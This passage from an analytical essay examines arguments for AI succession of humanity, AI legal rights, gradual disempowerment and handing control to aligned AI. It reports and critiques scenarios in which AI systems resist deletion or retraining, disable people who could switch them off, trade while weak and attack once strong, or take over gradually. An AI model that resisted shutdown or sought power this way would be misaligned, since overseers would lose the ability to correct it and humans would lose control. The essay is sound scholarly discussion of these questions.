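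Governments could prevent some of this by limiting copying or setting a minimum wage for ems. Hanson thought such rules would be hard to maintain unless they applied almost everywhere, since a city that allowed copying would quickly outgrow its neighbours. His starting assumption, that emulation would arrive before AI of similar ability, now looks weaker than that prediction. AI is already doing research, while emulation has not progressed beyond a worm, so ems would probably have to compete with machines designed for the job. A machine without childhood memories, a sense of humour or a simulated body should be cheaper to run than an em, and wages could then fall below the cost of running an em.

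### What would survive the competition

People who want to enhance themselves usually want to keep some parts of their lives, such as their friendships, curiosity or leisure. Competition could make these hard to keep. Suppose running an emulated person costs $2 for each hour the person experiences, or $48 a day. Someone who works 8 hours a day must earn $6 an hour to cover this, while someone who works 16 needs only $3. If employers can copy the second person freely, the wage falls towards $3, and the first can no longer afford to exist without savings or help. The same pressure would favour an emulated person who had deleted the wish for a family, or who had handed more and more thinking to an attached AI until little of the original mind was still in use.

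This result could come about without anyone wanting it. Each change could seem sensible to the person making it, and anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage to those who accepted. After an unbroken series of upgrades, the final worker might have less in common with the original human than an unenhanced neighbour does.

Laws or inherited wealth could protect people from competitive pressure. An uploaded person with a guaranteed income could still take Sundays off, for example. But a society able to guarantee that to uploaded people could probably do the same for biological people, who would then not need to merge with machines to survive. Enhancement might still be worth having for a longer life or a better memory, and enhanced people might be better at defending such guarantees. But it would let people keep up with machines that anyone can improve and copy only if they were willing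 to keep changing as fast as the machines do.

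## The case for letting machines replace humanity

If people can keep up with machines only by changing until little about them is still human, letting the machines replace them may not seem much worse. Some writers think it would be better, but for different reasons, so an objection to one argument may not apply to the others. The roboticist Hans Moravec saw the machines as humanity's children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks they will take over anyway and that people should be proud of it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that they could live better lives than we do, and the AI market researcher Dan Faggella argues that they could spread consciousness much further than we can.

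### Moravec's mind children

Moravec worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and published *Mind Children* in 1988. He pointed out that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that they now inherit more through culture. A human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes. That is roughly as much as 750 long books of plain text, and any town library holds more. Culture has so far depended on people to read the books and add to them, but if machines could do both, it could continue without people.

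Moravec compared our future to a theory from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals. The crystals used carbon molecules as tools until the molecules could copy themselves and life no longer needed clay. Moravec expected machines to replace us in the same way, and thought robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. People would live off the robots' work for a while. Eventually the robots would leave, like grown children, and humanity, their aged parent, would fade away.

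Thinking of machines as humanity's children is more a way of feeling about succession than an argument for it, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. Parents usually die of old age, not because their children displace them. They can also expect their children to share most of human nature, whereas a machine has only what its builders put into it, on purpose or by accident. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would be a child of the human mind in Moravec's sense, but humanity would have little reason to be proud of it.

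Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives a more careful version of the argument. Danaher starts from the idea that our lives have more meaning if other human-like lives continue after we die, and argues that artificial offspring could help provide that continuation. This reason for creating them is just as good if people also keep having children.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 discussion, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy one day. He gave his full case to Patel in a 2025 interview:

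1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", which is too strong. Even if each step independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 66 per cent.

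Chalmers's arguments give some support to the steps about understanding intelligence and passing the human level. The step about disunity is true today, but Sutton's argument requires it to stay true for as long as anyone might want to stop. His claim about power is the new one. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees largely because they are cleverer, but the cleverest people in a country seldom run it, because power also depends on what someone wants, who trusts them and what they can legally own. A very intelligent machine might not want power, or its owners might keep it from getting any. Sutton's list doesn't settle whether they could, which is the problem of control.

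He also gave Patel several reasons to welcome the change. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a great success. He sees this as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust made stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. People can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but he thinks engineers who design a mind will understand it and so can improve it much faster. He added that humanity's record is not very good, and that it feels to him like a choice whether we regard the machines as our offspring or as strangers.

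The idea of kinship did not reassure Patel. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He also pointed out that people don't fully understand the AI systems they are building, which weakens the case for celebrating them as products of design. Someone living under the last tsar might have wanted change but still asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree to teach the machines, but he said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because if nobody can organise humanity well enough to stop succession, people who don't want it can't refuse it.

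In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in Los Angeles in February, Sutton (2026) presented AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and with pride. But being inevitable does not make something worth embracing. People whose town is certain to flood should move their houses uphill, but they have no reason to be proud of the flood. Inevitability is a reason to prepare for succession and try to make it go well, which Sutton also recommends. His case for welcoming it has to rest on his claims about what is good, and those would be just as strong or weak if succession were avoidable.

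The same gap is wider in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems. But the universe also tends towards burnt-out stars, so its tendencies alone don't show what people should help bring about.

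### Shiller's argument from better lives

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), doesn't claim that anything is inevitable. He argues that humanity should choose to be replaced. His argument has five premises:

1. *Artificial minds.* People will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
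2. *Better lives.* It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so these beings could live much better lives than we do.
3. *Scarcity.* Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial beings.
4. *Low cost.* Humanity could die out without great harm to the people alive at the time.
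5. *Future beneficence.* If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.

He says it follows that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He means this to happen peacefully, with each generation smaller than the last and nobody killed or forbidden to have children. He leaves open whether we would be obliged to do it, and says only that it would be the good and decent thing for the species to do. In a footnote he adds that replacing all the animals too would be about as plausible, since wild animals suffer so much.

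Someone who holds the person-affecting view will reject future beneficence, because the artificial beings lose nothing if nobody creates them. Shiller replies that almost everyone already accepts a very similar principle. Suppose one climate policy leads to a future population with a well-being of 60 on some scale, and a dirtier one makes us slightly richer but leads to a population with a well-being of 40. Over a century or two, the choice of policy would also affect who meets whom and which children are born, so the two populations would consist of different people. Nobody in the second population would be worse off because of the dirtier policy, since they would not otherwise exist. Most people still think that policy is wrong. Shiller sees no good reason why it should be wrong to choose 40 over 60 for our own convenience but fine to choose humans at 60 over artificial beings at 90.

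One possible reason is that the climate case involves avoiding harm, while the other involves providing a benefit. Shiller thinks this distinction fails when our choice determines who exists, because we can only choose between futures with more or less well-being. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so if only those effects counted, we could hardly do anything.

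This is a strong reply to people who say we owe the future nothing but restraint. It is weaker against people who think Shiller's case involves a greater sacrifice than the climate case. We would be giving up not just some money but grandchildren and any human future, which many people care about even though they won't live to see it. He replies that the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. Whether that would comfort them probably depends on whether they could see the progeny as their own, as Moravec expected.

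Others argue that artificial lives would not be better than ours, because struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller accepts that some obstacles are good for us but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us the ideal number. We don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. If a certain amount of failure makes a life better, designers could build that amount into artificial lives.

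Shiller thinks it would be easier to create artificial beings than to perfect humans through medicine, because nobody designed human bodies to be repaired. He adds that even perfect humans would need farmland and living space. To those who value humanity for the variety it adds to the world, he answers that artificial beings could vary far more than people do. Small communities of humans could also remain for diversity's sake.

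That concession weakens the scarcity premise. If a few humans may stay, it matters how much room they would take from the machines, and machines don't have to live on Earth. The planet intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A machine civilisation that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth to ten billion humans, so human extinction would add hardly any well-being. Shiller's argument is strongest if artificial beings and humans have to share one planet.

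### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox, his central image is of consciousness as a flame, possibly the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss we can't imagine, he asks, shouldn't we let it? He thinks it would be silly to tie all our moral hopes forever to a creature with 23 pairs of chromosomes.

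Shiller compares the quality of lives, while Faggella is interested in how far consciousness and new kinds of value could spread. Faggella's case depends much less on Earth being crowded. But it doesn't obviously require anyone to die out, because humanity could pass consciousness and value on to machines and still survive.

The word "worthy" limits the claim. Part of Wright's (2026) January interview with Faggella was about which succession scenarios to avoid. But someone has to judge whether a machine is worthy. If humans judge by their own standards, they will be assessing something that is supposed to surpass those standards. If the machine judges, people who don't already trust it have little reason to accept its verdict. Faggella calls what he values "potentia", but the term doesn't make the judgement easier. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) could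 only suggest that it means something like the spark of life.

Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, used "worthy successor" differently, to mean a wiser civilisation. He sees AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly about what is good. Humanity would then grow into its successor, as a child grows into an adult.

### Loyalty to humans and the charge of speciesism

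At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of speciesism for preferring humans to future digital beings. Musk answered that he was pro-human. Speciesism means giving moral weight to a creature's species in itself, and people who use the word usually consider this a prejudice like racism. Shiller makes the same charge when he compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

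The best-known defence of the attachment is *The Human Prejudice*, by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. We can therefore put humans first because they matter most to us, without having to claim that they matter most in an absolute sense.

Williams's opponents want a reason for preferring humans. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, Williams says, we rush to help without asking about their other qualities. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer would rather base moral concern on qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those should count. One answer is that we value them, but we value being human too. Another is that the world is better for containing them, which Williams thinks brings back the idea that we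 matter to the universe. He also notes that racists, when pressed, have usually offered false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans mostly offer no further reason because they already count being human as one.

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They first want to rid us of our prejudices, but after careful study they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might agree with them on principle. Williams thinks that anyone who has given up all loyalty to humanity would struggle to say why they shouldn't agree, and that the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Shiller's argument is close to the aliens', except that he asks us to remove ourselves.

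The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu answered that Williams's opponents don't need a cosmic point of view, because they can appeal to things humans care about, such as relieving suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that someone who cares only about suffering and rationality is entitled to those values, but that those values have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humans does. This seems right, but it also means that a human who wants machines to take over can hold that view from a human standpoint.

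A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raises a harder problem. We condemn loyalty to one's race even though it is also a coherent idea, so Williams has to explain which loyalties are acceptable. One relevant difference may be who gets hurt. A racist employer rejects an actual applicant, but if people never build their successors, there is no one to reject. Loyalty to humanity is therefore easiest to defend before the machines exist. If conscious machines were already here, preferring humans could mean mistreating someone, which Williams's argument doesn't justify. He thought that concern for animals is part of being humane. Grau likewise claims only that being human can count morally, and leaves open how much.

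In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) tests the charge of speciesism with a different alien story. A fleet is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and a computer virus might stop it. Alexander bets that even Page would use the virus, although the aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His argument relies on rights to life, liberty and property instead of loyalty to our species, so it would also protect peaceful aliens from us. It wouldn't rule out a succession that violated nobody's rights.

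### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Shiller's and Faggella's arguments both depend on the successors being conscious. If they are not, they have no well-being, and replacing humanity would exchange billions of lives for machinery that experiences nothing. Alexander imagines an unconscious AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. It studies physics to make better paperclips, but it has no art or philosophy and cannot enjoy the results. He hopes that any system clever enough to outcompete us would also be conscious, but recognises that only a few ways of processing information might come with consciousness.

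Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and sketches an argument in a footnote. Like Chalmers, he thinks engineers could reproduce what neurons do. He adds that if the resulting creatures behaved like us because of similar processes, we should credit them with similar experiences, as we do with animals. This argument is fairly persuasive for a machine modelled closely on a brain, but much weaker for one built in some other way, where similar behaviour can mislead. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any, because the writing is full of them.

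Multiplying the benefit of replacing humanity by the chance that the machines would be conscious can favour replacement even when that chance is small. Suppose each artificial life would contain three times as much well-being as the human life it replaced if the machines were conscious, and none if they weren't. Replacement would then raise expected well-being if the chance of consciousness were above one in three. If the same resources could also support a hundred times as many machines as humans, a chance above one in 300 would be enough. Few people would stake everyone's future on those odds, which is a reason to distrust the calculation when so much depends on it.

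Anyone who does trust it has a strong reason to wait. The reasoning in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that a century's delay to study consciousness would be a tiny loss compared with losing the whole future. Unconscious machines would also have no reason to bring humans back. Shiller could accept waiting, because his thesis applies only once the better beings are possible, but the argument for waiting is a problem for those who want to build successors as fast as they can.

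Even if the machines were conscious, it might be unclear how many there were. Alexander would prefer successors who were clearly separate individuals, and isn't sure whether many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation or a single hive mind. If a million copies formed one mind, counting them as a million happy lives would overstate the number by a factor of a million.

### Whether everyone could agree to it

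The peaceful extinction Shiller describes is hard to reconcile with his promise that nobody would be stopped from having children. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the last. Starting from 8.3 billion people, humanity would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to die out.

But suppose 1 per cent of people refused, had three children per couple, and raised those children to do the same. Their numbers would grow by half each generation, and in about 340 years their 83 million would become 8.3 billion. Some of their descendants would surely change their minds, but people who want children tend to be the ones who raise the next generation. Humanity would die out voluntarily only if almost everyone agreed and kept agreeing for centuries. Otherwise somebody would have to use force, or make children so expensive or unappealing that people stopped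 having them.

There is no sign of agreement on that scale. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost all of the 8.3 billion people alive don't want digital beings to take over, and that advocates haven't thought about how the transition would unfold against those people's wishes. Torres cites no survey, but the advocates seem to agree that their view is unpopular. At a symposium on worthy successors in September 2025, Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

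Unlike a couple who choose not to have children, a company that built an uncontrollable successor to humanity would be deciding for everyone. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force. By that standard, secretly building a machine that nobody could stop would be a bad way to begin, even if the machine turned out to treat people well.

### Who wants replacement now

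The invitation-only symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences, and Vox published an account of it in May 2026. The dissenter was Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, though only a select group of humans would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said that the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI had learned from human text, but an abandoned library would preserve it in the same sense.

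Vox concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are interested, but not how many of them agree, and Vox found a range of opinions in the group. Vox also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online biography. This evidence is weaker, because people can admire the movement's enthusiasm for technology without wanting humanity to end.

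Headlines can also overstate the evidence. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The article's text says that some of them are pretty okay with the prospect, which is disturbing but isn't the same as hoping for it. Shapiro, who used to hold the view and now rejects it, described its supporters in November 2026 as a growing but still small chorus.

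The most prominent recent statement came from Musk, who posted on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In 2014 he had written that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In the reactions Torres collected, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the 2026 post terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also read it as a claim that we are building a successor species. The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and a computer keeps its bootloader after it has started. But Musk now describes as a success what he once hoped wasn't true, and he seems to have moved away from the position he took in his quarrel with Page.

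In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the attention to "AI successionism" is misleading. Torres distinguishes people who want separate machines to displace humanity from people who want to become the successors themselves, through enhancement or uploading. The second group often rejects the first group's plan, so a reader who hears only about successionists might think everyone else in Silicon Valley wants ordinary humans to continue. Torres puts Altman in the second group because Altman hopes humans will merge with machines, and cites Amodei's remark that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

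The distinction is useful because both plans could end with no biological humans. Even people who hope to transform themselves may only delay their replacement. Alexander points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

But Torres also calls the second group "pro-extinctionist", though many of them say they don't want humanity to go extinct. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out, but bases the charge on a prediction that superior beings would have no reason to keep people who were useless to them and used up valuable resources. If so, anyone who hopes for humans and their successors to live side by side is unintentionally working towards extinction. The prediction would be wrong if laws or mutual advantage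 could give the successors a reason to leave humans alone.

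## Coexistence through legal rights and trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law could make it worthwhile for machines to leave humans alone. They propose that AI systems of roughly human ability should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The purpose of these rights is to keep people safe, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

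### Why each side would strike first

An AI system today is the property of the company that made it. Suppose its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company would gain by deleting or retraining the old system, and is legally allowed to. A system that can plan ahead would foresee this, so it would have a reason to disable anyone able to switch it off. That would give people a reason to switch it off quickly.

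Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to permanently stop it from pursuing its goals. The numbers measure how well each side does.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

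Only the order of the numbers matters. That order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, and that striking first is better than waiting to be attacked.

Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because a machine that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A promise not to delete it might help, but only if the deal leaves both sides better off. In one example, where a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, humans make the AIs work for them, keep 3,500 and leave the AIs 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get by fighting. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no such deal would work, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 would leave the humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs would also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

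### How trade changes the game

A contract between humans and AIs never to attack each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people couldn't extort its earnings by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent until foreigners became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants.

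In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making them. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of bargains needed. This is too optimistic, because if each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per bargain. With one bargain a day, that allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year, but with one a month, only 0.7 per cent.

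Peace also requires trust, because each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AIs should choose it as long as they see more than a one-in-six chance that humans will too. If it is worth only 5,100, they need to be about 91 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, to show that humans intend to trade.

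They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but neither group in these studies could copy itself or become far more intelligent than the other within a few years.

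### How powerful the machines can be

The argument applies only to machines of moderate power. People can control weaker ones without giving them rights. A machine that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself would have little reason to trade. If the first candidates for rights are that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, humans are dead whether or not they grant rights.

Between these extremes, war would do both sides serious damage. If it destroyed a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would get an average of 40 per cent by fighting. Both would do better under any agreement that gave each of them more than that.

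A moderately powerful machine might use its earnings to become an overwhelmingly powerful one. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny it rights to privacy and reproduction. As a deterrent, people could build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if the machines attacked. The loss of production would hurt the machines much more than it hurt people.

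These measures might keep the two sides in balance if machines improve slowly. But 1,667 bargains, at one a day, would take more than four and a half years. If AI goes from moderate to overwhelming power in a year or two, as people who expect an intelligence explosion believe it will, the machines could do better by trading for a while and attacking later.

Legal rights for machines could also make it harder to hold people responsible. If a company's AI ruined a customer, the company could tell the customer to sue the AI, which might have no money. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by keeping the company liable as well, as employers often are for their employees' mistakes. The objection is strongest against granting rights early, while the company still controls what the machine does, because separate legal status would then mainly protect the company.

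### Comparative advantage and its limit

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Machines might buy people's land and computers, but people can sell those only once. After that, people would have only their work to sell, and the machines might do everything better than people can.

Salib and Goldstein think this is possible because of comparative advantage. Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

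A machine might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Steering repair robots would take computing time away from that goal, so it pays people to look after its servers. This works if the machine is short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to take all the power and let humans "starve in the dark".

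Even if people can still find work, it may not pay enough to live on. Alice hires Betty because Alice has limited time and can't copy herself. But if anyone can run another copy of a machine that does an hour of Betty's work for 50 cents, competition pushes Betty's wage towards 50 cents an hour, just as it pushes the wages of Hanson's emulated accountants towards the cost of running them. Betty would still have a comparative advantage in something, but a 60-hour week would earn her only $30, which wouldn't cover her rent and food.

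How far her wage falls depends on how scarce the machines are. If the chips that could replace her for an hour would earn $40 doing something else, she can charge nearly $40. As factories make more chips, that amount falls. Salib and Goldstein expect that people could become very rich by trading with machines, but accept that this isn't guaranteed. People who own shares or land might live well without working. But if they had no work to sell, the machines would have little reason to respect their property.

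### Gradual disempowerment

Even a lasting peace might not leave people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without any machine attacking anyone. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function, and that AI could remove this need.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Farmers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers get that money from their jobs. If machines do the work, most people lose that income. A company that wanted to keep its human staff would struggle to compete with companies that replaced theirs.

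People could lose economic influence and still get richer. Suppose humans and machines start with equal incomes, and human income then grows by 3 per cent a year while machine income grows by 30 per cent. After twenty years people are 80 per cent richer but account for only 1 per cent of all spending, so most businesses cater to machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land and energy and people can no longer afford necessities.

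Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas. This has limited the harm an idea can do, since a belief that kills all its followers dies with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful belief could keep spreading whatever happened to its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and companies trained new models on text that included them. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

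Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. That gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less. It might still hold elections, but officials could rely on AI to write and carry out the laws, and voters would have little influence.

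Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these institutions to correct another could backfire. If the state taxed the machines' profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Tobacco companies also spent some of their profits on lobbying and advertising for decades, and companies could do the same with profits from AI. Favourable laws would then bring them more profits to spend on influence.

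Nobody has to plan any of this, because each company or government only has to adopt whatever works best for it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, likewise conclude that humans can lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and AI could disrupt that ability without having any goals of its own.

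Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property, whereas Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets as one possible safeguard. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has a serious problem, because every successful bargain would give the machines more to spend on their own goals. The same rights could therefore make a violent takeover less likely and a peaceful one more likely.

### Whether people would let it happen

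*Gradual Disempowerment* may underestimate how much people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who saw their jobs disappearing could vote for limits on AI while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that gave up AI's economic benefits would fall behind those that didn't, so limits would need international agreement.

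Institutions may depend less on people's economic usefulness than some argue. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. These cases suggest that established rights can survive a change in who produces the wealth. But pensioners have working relatives and Norway still needs workers, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone to work.

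Earlier machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic without making workers unnecessary, and the workers' share of American income barely changed in a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of those machines did a narrow task, so people could move on to more complex work, but that AI may do the complex work too.

A healthy job market today doesn't show that people will be safe later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before the last tasks are automated. We should therefore expect wages to rise early on, whether or not a collapse follows.

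People disagree mainly about what happens after AI eliminates jobs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the gains would go to a few people, whether the job market would recover without government action, and whether the change would be worth the instability. Evidence could help to settle the first two questions but can't settle the third.

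Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Chin and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful because they think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling the machines.

### Votes and resources for digital minds

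Coexistence is even harder if the machines matter morally. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting them could be disastrous for humanity.

Suppose a country with 100 million voters gives every adult mind a vote, and one digital citizen starts copying itself. If the number of copies doubles each day, there will be 134 million after 27 days, enough to outvote everyone else. If each copy costs $10 to run on election day, someone could buy a majority for about $1.3 billion.

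A country could make all copies of a digital mind share one vote. That seems fair when the copies are new and nearly identical, but less fair after each has spent ten years with its own job and friends. The country could instead limit copying, though few people would accept a similar limit on human parents. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce but take no firm position on votes. They point out that foreign companies and many immigrants have secure property rights but cannot vote.

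Digital minds could also have very strong claims on resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If the only aim were to maximise well-being, such minds should get almost all resources.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that benefits enormously and a great many minds that each benefit a little. Someone who believes in equal shares can refuse to give a single digital mind more than a person gets, however much it would benefit. But if there are a thousand digital minds for every human, equal shares leave humanity with about a thousandth of the total.

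Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise, such as giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds had made the economy a million times larger, humanity's share would be a hundred times what the world produces now. But that share would be secure only if the machines chose to respect it or humans could still enforce it.

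## Proposals to hand control to aligned machines

If humanity's share of the world is safe only while the machines respect it, people could focus on building machines that will, then let them make the other big decisions too. Supporters call this handover. Humans would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but aligned AI would have the final say about the future. AI researchers were already discussing the idea when their employers began to argue about it publicly in the autumn of 2026.

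In his October essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander defended the idea of handing control to aligned AIs. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from succession. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

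The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo brought the idea to a wider audience in November with *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026). In it, an employee of a large AI company says that permanent rule by a benevolent AI isn't his preferred outcome, but that he can't see any other option once superintelligence exists and thinks it much better than everyone dying. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of this view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figures are a rough impression. They also combine people who want a handover with people who only expect one.

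### Alexander's five arrangements

Parekh lists the five arrangements in order, starting with the one closest to human rule. The first four names are allusions, which suggest roughly the following:

- *Kemalist AI.* Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the principles of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic, and it removed four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. An AI in this role would leave politics to people unless they broke certain basic rules.
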